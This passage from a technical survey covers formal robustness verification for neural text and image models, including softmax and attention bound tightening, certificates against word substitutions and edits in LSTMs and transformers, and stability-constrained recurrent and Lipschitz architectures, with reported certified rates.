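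A box with K scores has 2ᴷ corners, but almost all of them can be ruled out. Let ρ be the minimum weighted average of c over the box. To reach it, any token with c below ρ must have its highest score, because more weight on it lowers the average, and any token with c above ρ must have its lowest. If the tokens are sorted by increasing c, those at their highest score therefore come before those at their lowest, which leaves only K + 1 possible places to switch. For 32 tokens, this leaves 33 corners out of more than four billion.

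Take three tokens with c = 1, 2 and 4, and let every score range from 0 to 1. The four candidates are:

- no score raised: 2.33
- the first score raised: 1.85
- the first two scores raised: 1.89
- all three scores raised: 2.33

The minimum is 1.85, and only the first token has a value below it, as the rule requires. Running totals make each candidate quick to compute, so sorting takes most of the time, and that time grows as K log K.

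Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can give a higher lower bound using only the numbers cⱼ and the score intervals. The minimum occurs at a point in the box, so any higher bound would be false there. A better certificate has to use the relations among scores and values that the intervals leave out.

They built this solver into a linear bound verifier and tested it on MNIST digits cut into square patches, with every pixel allowed to change. Each model had one attention layer followed by a linear classifier. The rates below count only correctly classified images. Pixels range from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.03 is about 8 of the 255 grey levels.

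| Task | Patches | Pixel change | Standard linear bounds | With exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

These bounds are non-trivial even in the strict sense for telling zeros from ones, but not for classifying ten digits, although the models are 87.5% accurate.

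The gain also shrinks once the model includes the feed-forward network that normally follows attention. For a model with 70.8% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the exact softmax raises the certified rate at a pixel change of 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0% of all images. Here the softmax is no longer the main source of looseness. In a tiny case with one attention row, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found a gap of 0.205 after solving the softmax exactly. Of this, 0.157 came from treating the values as fixed at their lower limits and 0.048 from treating the scores as independent. In another case, the ReLU layer after attention left a gap of 0.625.

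Better softmax bounds can't close these gaps. The softmax isn't a bottleneck in computing time either, since sorting and checking take about 0.0002 of the 1.13 seconds each image takes. Nearly all the rest is used to compute the intervals and coefficients that the solver needs.

### Mixing the planes for each product

Liu and colleagues tighten the products instead. As the previous section explained, each product of a query and a key coordinate has two equally good lower planes, P₁ and P₂, one for each of two opposite corners. The larger of the two is the better bound at any given point. It can be written with a ReLU:

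max(P₁, P₂) = P₁ + ReLU(P₂ − P₁)

Verifiers have long bounded ReLU(x) from below by a line αx, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Using this line here gives

xy ≥ (1 − α)P₁ + αP₂

so α simply sets the mix of the two planes. Shi and colleagues' method is the special case α = 0. One could also reach this formula without the ReLU, by averaging the planes as Prover does for LSTMs. The ReLU form mainly makes it easy to borrow methods for choosing α.

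Liu and colleagues borrow two rules for choosing between P₁ and P₂. The faster one chooses P₂ if the range of P₂ − P₁ extends further above zero than below, and P₁ if it extends further below. But if the query and the key have separate intervals, as in the published formulas, the range always runs from −w to w, where w is the product of the two interval widths, so the rule has no basis for a choice. The gains they report for it must come from tighter ranges in the code or from the way it handles ties.

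The slower method adjusts every α by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the final margin, stopping when the bound becomes positive. This is valid because every setting of the α values gives a sound bound.

They tested both methods on models of width 512 with one to six layers, and on TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with four layers of width 312. In 2020, Shi and colleagues had left out BERT-like pre-trained models because they considered them too hard to bound tightly. Each of the ten models had 140 tasks, in which one word's vector could change by a limited ℓ₁ distance.

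With one layer, the slower method's certified radii were about as large as the 2020 method's. With six layers they were up to 3.6 times as large, and for TinyBERT up to 2.7 times. It makes sense that the slower method has a greater advantage in deeper models, because when only one word is perturbed, it can improve almost nothing in the first layer's scores.

For the six-layer SST model, the search took 974 seconds on average to find one radius, compared with 11 seconds for the 2020 method. The faster rule took 13 seconds and gained up to a factor of 1.8, though it sometimes did worse than the original.

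Liu and colleagues also combined their mixed planes with Wei and colleagues' softmax bounds on a three-layer SST model. At one fixed perturbation size, the softmax bounds raised the lower bound on the margin by 1.2% on average, the mixed planes by 0.5%, and both together by 1.6%. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two methods remove different errors. However, a 1.6% improvement will rarely turn a failed proof into a successful one.

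### Splitting attention into cases

GenBaB, the splitting verifier mentioned earlier for LSTMs, can also handle the products and divisions in attention. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* describes how it chooses where to split a neuron's range. For each type of operation, GenBaB precomputes the split points that leave the smallest total gap between the upper and lower bounds, and stores them in a lookup table. If a neuron feeds several nonlinear operations, GenBaB adds up their gaps. To choose which neuron to split, it uses linear bounds it has already computed to estimate the benefit of splitting each one, because recomputing the bounds for every candidate would take too long.

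The improvement can be large for strongly curved functions. On a feed-forward network with sine activations, GenBaB raised the share of proved cases from 4% to 60%. It also outperformed earlier verifiers in tests that included LSTMs and small vision transformers, which apply attention to image patches.

Each cut helps more in attention, because a query coordinate is multiplied by the matching coordinate of every key. In a 32-token sentence, one cut tightens 32 products at once. But a full-sized layer still has far more products than a verifier can cut in practice.

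Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested how much splitting helps on very small attention blocks with four tokens. They gave α,β-CROWN, the tool that contains GenBaB, up to 600 seconds per case. At width 32, it proved 7 of 24 cases and took 395 seconds on average. Optimised linear bounds without splitting proved 6 of those 7 in under 2 seconds each. At width 16 with a larger perturbation, both methods proved 12 of 24. The exact softmax solver, which tightens the bound on only that one operation, proved 12 cases at width 32 and 15 at width 16, in about 0.04 seconds each.

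α,β-CROWN won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2023 and 2024. The 2023 competition included a benchmark of small vision transformers, but the overall ranking combines results from many kinds of networks, most of them without attention. The wins therefore say little about how well the tool copes with transformers.

### The largest models so far

The table lists the largest models and the strongest results. For the text models, the time is how long it takes to find the certified radius of one word by binary search. For the others, it is the time for one certification attempt at a fixed perturbation size.

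| Verifier | Layers | Width | Tokens | Positions changed | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, run by Zhang and colleagues | 12 | 512 | under 32 | 1 | ℓ₂ radius 0.009 (SST) | 71 |
| DeepT, run by Zhang and colleagues | 12 | 128 | under 32 | 1 | ℓ₂ radius 0.025 (Yelp) | 112 |
| Mixed planes, Liu and colleagues | 6 | 512 | – | 1 | up to 3.6 times the 2020 method's radius | 974 |
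| Mixed planes, Liu and colleagues | 4 (TinyBERT) | 312 | – | 1 | up to 2.7 times the 2020 method's radius | 281 |
| Exact softmax with feed-forward network | 1 | 32 | 16 | all | 14.3% certified at 0.02 (MNIST) | 1.1 |
| Exact softmax, attention only | 1 | 32 | 4 | all | 50% certified at 0.03 (artificial data) | 0.04 |
| Splitting with α,β-CROWN | 1 | 32 | 4 | all | 29% certified at 0.03 (artificial data) | 395 |

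The top row has the largest model, certified with a method from 2020. But a verifier of this kind can return some positive radius for almost any network, so size alone is a poor measure of progress. At width 512 on SST, the radius certified by the same method falls from 0.219 with three layers to 0.060 with six and 0.009 with twelve. Zhang and colleagues don't report the distance to the nearest harmful word. In Shi and colleagues' three-layer SST models, that distance was about 0.59. If it is similar here, the 12-layer certificate covers about 1.5% of it.

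The table also shows a trade-off between depth and the number of positions that may change. All the deep models have one perturbed word, and the models in which every position may change have one layer. Zhang and colleagues did test GaLileo on vision transformers of width 64 with every pixel perturbed. The average ℓ∞ radius was 0.00068 with two layers, about a sixth of one grey level, and 0.0000098 with four. An 8-bit image can't change by less than one grey level, so these certificates would be worthless even if GaLileo's formulas were sound.

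All the text models in the table are encoders that classify a whole sentence, mostly as positive or negative. Two-class classification is an easy case for a verifier because there is only one margin to prove.

### What no verifier can do, and what today's verifiers can't do yet

The undecidability theorem in the previous section applies to questions about sentences of any length. A verifier for such questions must sometimes fail or run forever, however much computing power it has. Bollig covers a similar result for recurrent networks.

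A robustness certificate requires much less. In principle, a verifier can keep splitting the perturbation set into smaller pieces. As the pieces shrink, the bounds on each one approach the network's true outputs. Unless the smallest margin is exactly zero, the verifier eventually either proves a positive margin everywhere or finds an input that changes the answer.

The obstacle is computing time. Halving a single 128-coordinate word vector along every coordinate already gives 2¹²⁸ pieces, or about 3 × 10³⁸. More efficient methods avoid most of these cuts, but the problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every network.

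Robustness can be computed exactly for small models with a simpler kind of attention. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied transformers that replace softmax with sparsemax, which can give some tokens a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so binary variables can encode it exactly, much as they do for a ReLU. The products of queries and keys remain as quadratic constraints. Solving the resulting mixed-integer quadratic program gives the largest perturbation the model can withstand, and standard solvers can do this if the program is small enough. They used two preprocessing steps to speed up the solver and applied the method to a lane departure warning system for cars.

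The certified radius of a sentiment classifier shrinks quickly from one layer to three, and these limits on exact verification don't explain why. DeepT and the mixed planes have already raised the certified radius several times over for the same network, so much of the shortfall in deep models comes from the verification methods rather than the models.

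## What changes when the perturbation is a change of words?

Most of the certificates so far cover short movements of a word's vector in any direction. But someone editing a sentence can only replace, delete, insert or repeat words, so the perturbation set is a finite list of sentences. These sentences can lie far apart in vector space, and their lengths vary.

### Balls and lists of edits

A ball or box around a word's vector contains infinitely many points, but almost none of them is the vector of another word. In the RNN-Guard tests, another word is inside the box only if its vector is within 0.03 of the original in all 50 coordinates. If each coordinate independently had a 50% chance of being that close, this would happen for about one pair of words in 10¹⁵, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words has only about 10⁹ pairs. Synonyms are more alike than random words, but a certificate for a box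 this small may still not cover any real substitution.

It is hard to find both certified radii and measured distances between synonyms for the same model. For Shi and colleagues' three-layer Yelp model, the nearest word that changed the answer was on average about 15 times as far away as the certified radius, but a synonym that leaves the answer unchanged could be closer than that word. However, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, note that synonyms are not necessarily close together in embedding space. When they switched to word vectors tuned to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart, they could verify up to 33.2% more examples.

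Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) came closest to a direct test in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*. They ran POPQORN with a ball around each word large enough to include its furthest synonym, allowing up to three substitutions per sentence. POPQORN certified 28% of 100 movie review sentences for an ordinary LSTM. So a ball certificate can sometimes cover real synonyms, though it probably helps that many words have few or no synonyms.

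When the list of possible word changes is finite, a computer can sometimes check every item. With up to three synonym substitutions, no SST sentence in Huang and colleagues' test set had more than 5,136 variants. Running the network on every variant of a sentence gives an exact answer for any architecture, with no relaxation.

These exhaustive checks also show that attacks can overestimate robustness. Huang and colleagues trained a character-based classifier on adversarial examples and allowed three typos per sentence, each replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key. The classifier's accuracy was 74.9% under attack but 25.8% when they checked every variant.

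Enumerating every variant soon becomes infeasible because the number of variants grows exponentially with the number of edits. Three typos can turn one sentence into up to 1.4 million variants. If every word in a long film review can change at once, the median review has 10³¹ variants, according to Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*.

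### Enclosing the substitutes

To cover that many variants, a verifier has to enclose them in a simpler set. Jia and colleagues use a box for each word, bounded in every coordinate by the smallest and largest values among the vectors of the word and its allowed substitutes. The boxes for different words are independent, so the certificate covers every combination of substitutions.

The box can be much larger than the set of words it encloses. Suppose three synonyms have the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). A neuron that subtracts the second coordinate from the first outputs 0 for all three, but the box also contains (1, 3) and (3, 1), so interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2.

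Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a trainable layer that transforms each word vector separately. The verifier runs every substitute through this layer before drawing the box. In the example, a layer that computes the difference would give a box of width zero. Without the layer, or with the box drawn before it, they couldn't train a convolutional network (which combines neighbouring words) to a certified rate above 52.2% on their development data.

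Huang and colleagues allow at most δ substitutions and use a different shape. Let x be the sentence's vectors joined end to end, and let dₘ be the change to x caused by the m-th possible single substitution. The shape is the convex hull (the smallest convex set containing given points) of x and all the points x + δdₘ.

This hull contains every sentence with up to δ substitutions. For two substitutions, for example,

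x + d₁ + d₂ = ½(x + 2d₁) + ½(x + 2d₂),

so the edited sentence lies halfway between two of the stretched corners.

If replacing each of 20 words could raise a neuron's input by 1, independent boxes would allow a total rise of 20, while the hull for three substitutions allows only 3. The hull is less tight when the words have unequal effects. If the three largest possible rises are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the true maximum is 1.6, but the hull allows 3 because one of its corners moves the first word three times the distance to its synonym. The verifier computes the first layer's output at each corner of the hull and takes the smallest and largest values, then uses ordinary intervals for the remaining layers.

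One could avoid bounds by giving all synonyms the same vector. Jia and colleagues found that chains of near-synonyms would then merge 19,122 of their 50,000 words into one group, which would contain "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". About half of the vocabulary had no substitutes.

### Training against the bounds

Interval bounds are almost useless on ordinary text classifiers, so both groups trained their networks to have tighter ones. Jia and colleagues minimise

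(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss,

where κ controls how much weight the bound gets. Training starts with boxes shrunk to a point and gradually expands them to full size. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered the certified rate of their convolutional network by 5 percentage points.

The experiments used IMDB film reviews and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. For each SNLI pair, the network decides whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Only words in the hypothesis could change. In the table, an input counts as certified only if the network also classifies it correctly.

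| Data | Network | Ordinary training, under attack | Ordinary training, certified | Certified training, under attack | Certified training, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | convolutional | 7.9% | 0.1% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 6.9% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI | attention | 40.3% | 1.4% | 73.7% | 72.4% |

After certified training, the certified rate is within two percentage points of the accuracy under attack, so the bounds on these networks are tight. The LSTM is still clearly worse than the convolutional network. Jia and colleagues suggest that its bounds may be loose because errors grow over its long chain of computations. Since the gap after training is so small, loose bounds probably hurt the LSTM during training, when it loses useful behaviour that can't be bounded tightly.

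Certified training lowered the convolutional network's ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%. The network reached only 86% on its own training data, so poor generalisation does not fully explain the drop. Each pass through the data took two to four times as long as usual, but certifying 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds, compared with over 3 hours for the attack.

The accuracy of Huang and colleagues' character-based SST classifier fell by a similar amount, from 79.8% to 74.2%, but the share of sentences it classified correctly under every combination of three typos rose from 10.3% to 73.1%.

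### Memoizing over edits in an LSTM

These certificates don't apply if the sentence changes length. *CERT-ED* (2024) points out that inserting a single word voids any certificate that covers only substitutions, including those from RanMASK, which takes a vote over randomly masked copies of the text. An insertion or deletion shifts every later word, so the verifier can't simply bound each position with a box.

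ARC (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) handles such edits for LSTMs. It describes them in a small language that *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) introduced for robust training. Each edit has a rule for where it applies, a rule for what replaces the matched words, and a limit on how often it can occur. For example, an edit might delete up to two stop words, such as "to" and "the".

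ARC relies on the fact that many edited sentences begin in the same way. An LSTM's next state depends only on its current state and the next word, so the verifier can compute the state for a shared beginning once and store it. This is memoization. Let H(j, e) be the set of states the LSTM can reach after the first j words of the original sentence, with exactly e edits used. If the only allowed edit is deleting a stop word, then H(j, e) is the union of two sets:

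- the states reached by reading word j from any state in H(j − 1, e)
- all the states in H(j − 1, e − 1), if word j is a stop word and the edit deletes it

For a substitution, the second set contains the states reached by reading a synonym in place of word j. For a duplication, it contains the states reached by reading word j twice. The table lists the word sequences that produce each set for "to the movie" with at most one deletion.

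| Original words processed | No deletion | One deletion |
|---|---|---|
| to | "to" | nothing read yet |
| to the | "to the" | "the", "to" |
| to the movie | "to the movie" | "the movie", "to movie" |

Memoization avoids repeated work, but the sets still grow quickly. ARC therefore replaces each union with the smallest box that contains it. In the last row, the LSTM reads "movie" once from a box that covers both "the" and "to". With two kinds of edit, each allowed twice, the verifier tracks nine boxes through the sentence, one for each combination of edits used, and at the end checks that the classification is correct throughout all of them. For a fixed set of edits, the work grows linearly with sentence length.

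Merging states into boxes loses precision. If one edit leads to a value between 1 and 2 and another to a value between 10 and 12, the merged interval runs from 1 to 12 and mostly contains values that neither edit can produce.

Zhang and colleagues tested ARC on SST2, a two-class version of SST. Each kind of edit can occur up to twice. The edit sets were small enough to check exhaustively, so the last column gives the exact share of sentences that the LSTM classifies correctly under every allowed edit.

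| Allowed edits | Training | Accuracy | Certified | Robust by exhaustive check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete stop words, substitute synonyms | ordinary | 84.6% | 4.6% | 68.9% |
| Delete stop words, substitute synonyms | with ARC | 82.5% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| Duplicate words, substitute synonyms | ordinary | 84.6% | 0.5% | 55.1% |
| Duplicate words, substitute synonyms | with ARC | 80.2% | 55.4% | 64.0% |
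| Delete stop words, duplicate words | ordinary | 84.6% | 1.2% | 65.2% |
| Delete stop words, duplicate words | with ARC | 82.6% | 69.4% | 74.6% |

The ordinary LSTM was already robust on more than half of the sentences, but ARC could prove this for almost none of them. In the first pair of rows, training with ARC raises true robustness by 8 percentage points and the certified rate by 68. Most of the increase in the certified rate therefore comes from making the network easier to verify.

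The bounds loosen as the number of edits grows. For an LSTM trained with up to two duplications and two substitutions, the certified rate is 63.7% when each edit can occur once and 49.5% when each can occur three times. The exact rates are 67.3% and 61.9%, so the gap more than triples. With up to five of each edit, the largest perturbation sets contain about 10¹⁰ sentences, and ARC certifies 41.7% of the test set. ARC takes an average of 3.6 minutes to process the whole test set on one GPU.

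In the synonym comparison with POPQORN, ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence and POPQORN took 12.7 minutes. For an LSTM trained with ARC, ARC certified 67% of the sentences, compared with 22% for POPQORN, which crashed on another 45%. But for the ordinary LSTM, ARC certified only 5%, compared with 28% for POPQORN, even though POPQORN's balls contain many points that aren't words. So its linear bounds more than offset the larger perturbation set there.

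Allowing fewer edits during training also preserves accuracy. On IMDB, a bidirectional LSTM (which reads the text in both directions) reached 87.7% accuracy when trained with ARC for one substitution, and ARC certified 77.8% of the reviews against a single substitution. With Jia and colleagues' training, which covers any number of substitutions, the accuracy was 76.8%, and ARC certified 67.0% of the reviews against a single substitution.

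A network can also be robust without being certifiable. ASCC, a training method that provides no certificates, produced a network that withstood every pair of substitutions on 80.8% of the reviews, compared with 78.2% for ARC's network. ARC could certify none of the reviews for the ASCC network, but it certified 71.0% for its own.

### Reading attention as a recurrence

*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) extends ARC to attention in a new version called ARC-Tran. "Decoder-only" here means that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, as in GPT-style language models.

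The first problem is that deleting one word moves all the later words to new positions, and a transformer adds a different position vector to the word vector at each position. ARC-Tran therefore keeps the word and position vectors separate. If word j of the original sentence ends up in position i, its input is tⱼ + pᵢ, where t is the word vector and p the position vector.

The second problem is that attention uses every earlier word, whereas an LSTM needs only its current state. The verifier could store boxes for all the earlier keys and values, but these boxes would not record how many edits had occurred. Suppose one substitution is allowed in the sentence "A B", giving "a B" or "A b". Separate boxes for the two positions would also allow "a b", which uses two substitutions.

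ARC-Tran instead computes attention as a running average. Let sᵢ be the score between the final word's query and word i's key, and let vᵢ be word i's value. Starting with g₁ = s₁ and f₁ = v₁, the updates are

gᵢ = log(exp(gᵢ₋₁) + exp(sᵢ))

fᵢ = σ(sᵢ − gᵢ₋₁)vᵢ + σ(gᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ)fᵢ₋₁

g is the logarithm of the total weight so far, and f is the weighted average so far. The sigmoid computes each new word's share of the average, which is its weight divided by the new total. If three words have equal scores and values 1, 2 and 6, f goes from 1 to 1.5 to 3, which is their ordinary average. After the last word, f equals the usual attention output, so ARC can carry f and g through the sentence as it carries an LSTM's state.

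The update for f has the same form as a GRU's. ARC-Tran writes it in two ways, as fᵢ₋₁ plus a share of the difference between vᵢ and fᵢ₋₁, and as vᵢ minus a share of that difference, then keeps the overlap of the two intervals. With the ranges from the earlier GRU example, the overlap is [0.33, 0.77]. The exact range was [0.43, 0.67] and took only four evaluations to find, so ARC-Tran could have tighter intervals with little extra computation.

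This approach loses attention's main advantage over recurrence, because errors in the bounds build up from word to word. It is also slower, because a GPU can compute ordinary attention in parallel but has to compute the running average one word at a time.

On SST2 with up to two duplications and two substitutions, the transformer trained with ARC-Tran has 79.2% accuracy and a certified rate of 64.8%, compared with 79.9% and 9.1% under ordinary training. The LSTM's certified rate for the same edits is 55.4%. But the transformer is also more robust under exhaustive checking, at 72.7% compared with the LSTM's 64.0%, so the gap between certified and true robustness is about the same for both. The transformer's higher certified rate therefore mostly reflects a more robust model rather than tighter bounds.

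The test model is small, with one attention layer, two heads and no layer normalization. Adding a second layer would be difficult because its keys and values would depend on the first layer's attention outputs at every position. Each position has its own query, so the verifier would need a separate running average for each position.

### Proving that deletion doesn't raise confidence

All these certificates guarantee that an edit leaves the answer unchanged. *Towards Verified Robustness Under Text Deletion Interventions* (Welbl, Huang and colleagues, 2020) instead proves that deleting words from the premise never makes the model more confident in its original answer. This requirement addresses models that ignore most of their input. For 20% of the SNLI test set, a search found ways to delete at least 78% of the premise's words without lowering the model's confidence.

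They verify a decomposable attention model, which compares every word in the premise with every word in the hypothesis and ignores word order. Deleting a word removes its attention weight and scales up the others so that they sum to one again. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the first word changes the others to 0.6 and 0.4. The verifier can compute the new weights exactly for a single deletion.

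For any number of deletions, the method bounds two quantities. The first is the attention-weighted average of the premise's word vectors. Each coordinate of this average lies between the smallest and largest values of that coordinate among the words, whatever the weights are. The second is a sum with one positive term per premise word. It is smallest when only the word with the smallest term remains, and largest when only that word is deleted. With terms 2, 3 and 5, the sum after deletion is between 2 and 8. The method then propagates both bounds through the remaining layers as intervals.

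On SNLI, the verifier proves the property for 2.8% of the test pairs after ordinary training, counting only pairs that the model classifies correctly. Training against the bounds raises this share to 18.4% and lowers accuracy from 77.2% to 75.5%. On MNLI, a more varied dataset of the same kind, it raises the verified share from 7.8% to 17.4% but lowers accuracy from 60.0% to 45.0%.

These rates are low mainly because the property is false for most inputs, not because the bounds are loose. For the specially trained SNLI model, only 19.3% of the test pairs were classified correctly and had no counterexample that a search could find, so tighter bounds could raise the rate by at most about 0.9 percentage points.

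Requiring that a model never become more confident when words are deleted isn't always desirable either. If the premise is "The boy is perhaps holding a toy", deleting "perhaps" should make the model more confident that the boy is holding a toy. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that qualifying words can be exceptions but say they are very rare in their data.

They also expect two difficulties in extending the method to BERT. Interval bounds loosen with depth, and BERT splits some words into several tokens, so deleting one word may remove more than one token.

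All the word-level verifiers described here have been tested only on classifiers, even though ARC-Tran's attention is the kind that text generators use. A classifier has a fixed set of labels, and replacing a word with a synonym should rarely change the correct label, but it may change the correct translation. In 2019, Jia and colleagues called it an open question whether interval bounds could be non-trivial for machine translation.

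## Can a model be built so that its bounds stay tight?

Certified training makes a network easier to verify without changing its architecture. A more direct approach is to choose the architecture, or restrict the weights, so that errors in the bounds can't build up. This works for some recurrent networks and for image models without attention. Attention models built this way have so far been inaccurate, very small or barely certifiable.

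### A GRU that forgets

If every step of a recurrent network shrinks the difference between any two states, old errors in the bounds fade instead of building up. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, by Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini, derives a condition on a GRU's weights that guarantees this.

Imagine running the same GRU twice, with slightly different inputs and starting states, all between −1 and 1. Let Δ be the largest difference between the two states in any coordinate, and δ the largest difference between the inputs. For one neuron, write z, h and u for the update gate, old state and candidate in one run, and z′, h′ and u′ for the other. Its two new states then differ by

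z(h − h′) + (z − z′)(h′ − u′) + (1 − z)(u − u′).

Write ‖W‖ for the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W, and z̄, r̄ and ū for the largest values that the update gate, reset gate and candidate can reach. The three parts have these bounds:

- The old states contribute at most zΔ.
- The sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, so the update gates differ by at most ¼‖Wᶻ‖Δ plus a multiple of δ. This is multiplied by h′ − u′, which is at most 1 + ū.
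- The candidates differ by at most ‖Wᵘ‖(r̄ + ¼‖Wʳ‖)Δ plus a multiple of δ, and 1 − z multiplies this difference.

Differences shrink if the factors in front of Δ add up to less than 1. Subtracting z from both sides and dividing by 1 − z gives the condition

‖Wᵘ‖(r̄ + ¼‖Wʳ‖) + ¼‖Wᶻ‖(1 + ū)/(1 − z̄) < 1.

If it holds, there are positive constants κ < 1 and α such that Δₜ ≤ (1 − κ)Δₜ₋₁ + αδ at every step, and therefore

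Δₜ ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗΔ₀ + αδ/κ.

The first term fades as t grows, so the starting state has less and less effect on the network. The second term doesn't depend on t, so small input changes have small effects however long the sequence is.

This gives a certificate that a verifier can check with one run of the network. If the margin is g·h + c and every input may change by up to ε, the margin can fall by at most αε/κ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in g. Plain interval bounds also stop growing with sequence length, provided the verifier clips every state interval to [−1, 1]. The interval widths obey the same inequality because the derivation already replaces weights by their absolute values, as interval arithmetic does.

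The condition is very strict, however. The formula for r̄ never gives less than ½, so the absolute values of the weights in each row of Wᵘ must sum to less than 2. With 32 neurons, their average must be below about 0.06. If the update gate can reach 0.99, which a neuron needs for a long memory, the absolute values in each row of Wᶻ must sum to less than 0.04. The gate can then hardly react to anything the network has read before. A GRU that meets the condition also can't remember indefinitely that a text began with "not".

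Bonassi and colleagues tested the condition on a simulated system of four connected water tanks, using a GRU with three layers of seven neurons. Its predictions had a fit of 97.05% with the condition enforced and 97.21% without it. Enforcing the condition increased training from 383 to 640 passes through the data. The effect of the tanks' initial water levels also fades over time, so forcing the network to forget its initial state was unlikely to hurt its accuracy on this task. Language would be a harder test because it often depends on distant words.

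The unconstrained GRU exceeded the limit of 1 by more than 3,000. It may still have been stable, because the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, and dividing by 1 − z̄ produces huge numbers whenever the weights allow a gate close to 1.

### Recurrences whose intervals stop growing

The condition holds automatically if Wᶻ, Wʳ and Wᵘ are all zero, so that the gates and the candidate depend only on the input. The minGRU, a simplified GRU, is built roughly like this. Xie and Alanwar, in their paper of November 2026, study it together with Mamba, a recurrent architecture for language models. Both update each neuron by

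hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where the decay aₜ is between 0 and 1. The network computes aₜ and uₜ from the layer's recent inputs, never from the state, and each neuron's old value affects only that neuron.

Suppose a neuron's decay always lies between 0.88 and 0.92 and its new input uₜ between 0.4 and 0.6. The lower limit on its state settles at 0.4/(1 − 0.88) ≈ 3.3 and the upper limit at 0.6/(1 − 0.92) = 7.5. If the decay and the input can vary independently, the state can come arbitrarily close to either limit, so the interval is as tight as possible. Xie and Alanwar call such bounds "exact in time".

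The interval bounds are exact only relative to the ranges of aₜ and uₜ, which can be very loose. In ordinary trained models, intervals overstated the effect of tiny perturbations by a factor of roughly 500 to 178,000. This factor hardly changed as the text before the document grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

How tight the bounds stay depends on the shape of the enclosing set as well as the recurrence. Some state-space models (the family Mamba belongs to) multiply each state by a complex number, which rotates it. Rotation causes the wrapping effect described earlier if the enclosing sets are boxes, but not if they are disks, because a rotated disk is still a disk. Xie and Alanwar prove that for a fixed sequence of rotations, a disk's radius is at most π/2 times what is needed, for any number of steps.

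Boxes and disks were compared on the same trained networks, which were 88% and 84.5% accurate. With boxes, the overstatement factor was about 10⁶⁵ for a document on its own, and the numbers overflowed after about 1,000 more tokens. With disks, the factor stayed around 5,000 to 6,000 at every length. Since the networks were the same, the verifier caused the entire difference.

Interval bounds don't stay tight in standard GRUs and LSTMs, because the gates depend on the state and the weight matrices mix neurons. Xie and Alanwar changed one token at various distances from the end of the text. At 16 steps, the median radius certified with intervals was at most about 0.01% of the radius for a token adjacent to the end, and from 128 steps on, intervals certified nothing. On the median document, interval widths grew by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per token, even though the trained cells shrank small differences.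 Better verifiers recover some of this loss. Linear bounds still worked at 64 steps, but each took almost three minutes to compute. For most documents, zonotopes worked up to 128 steps with the GRU and 512 with the LSTM.

Even with the right recurrence, a model needs special training to give useful certificates against word substitutions. Training on short texts can leave neurons whose intervals become wide in longer texts. In Mamba and minGRU, a neuron with a decay close to 1 also takes in new information slowly, so its interval widens slowly. With a decay of 0.9999, the interval reaches only about 5% of its final width after 512 tokens, and the training objective hardly penalises the neuron.

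Xie and Alanwar address this by training against a bound that covers inputs of any length. Their models classified film reviews preceded by any number of copies of a fixed block of text, and every word, including those in the copies, could change to one of up to eight near-synonyms. A small minGRU-type model reached 83.7% accuracy, with 72.2% of reviews certified for every number of copies. Mamba kept nearly all its certificates under the same training, but its accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs.

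These models also had a cap on their memory, and after 4,096 neutral tokens they retained no detectable trace of the review. On a separate memory task, only a cap of twice the required span preserved both the memory and the certificates. The certificate also covers only repetitions of the chosen block, not other text that might come before a review.

### Attention with a Lipschitz bound

Unlike standard attention, Kim and colleagues' distance-based version has a global Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the bound on this constant depends on the length of the sequence but not on the size of the inputs.

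*CertViT* (2023) applies this attention to vision transformers, including pre-trained ones whose standard attention it converts. It reports that simply forcing the Lipschitz constant down makes these models hard to train and leaves both ordinary and certified accuracy very low, so it lowers the constant more gradually. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) instead removes attention and moves some features of each image patch to neighbouring patches.

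The table uses figures that Menon and colleagues collected. An image counts as certified if the model classifies it correctly and no change with an ℓ₂ length of up to 36/255 can alter the answer. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| How positions exchange information | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 certified | Tiny ImageNet accuracy | Tiny ImageNet certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
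| Distance-based attention | 75.1% | 33.1% | 36.3% | 2.3% |
| Fixed shifts | 71.8% | 63.2% | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| Convolution | 87.0% | 78.1% | 48.4% | 37.0% |

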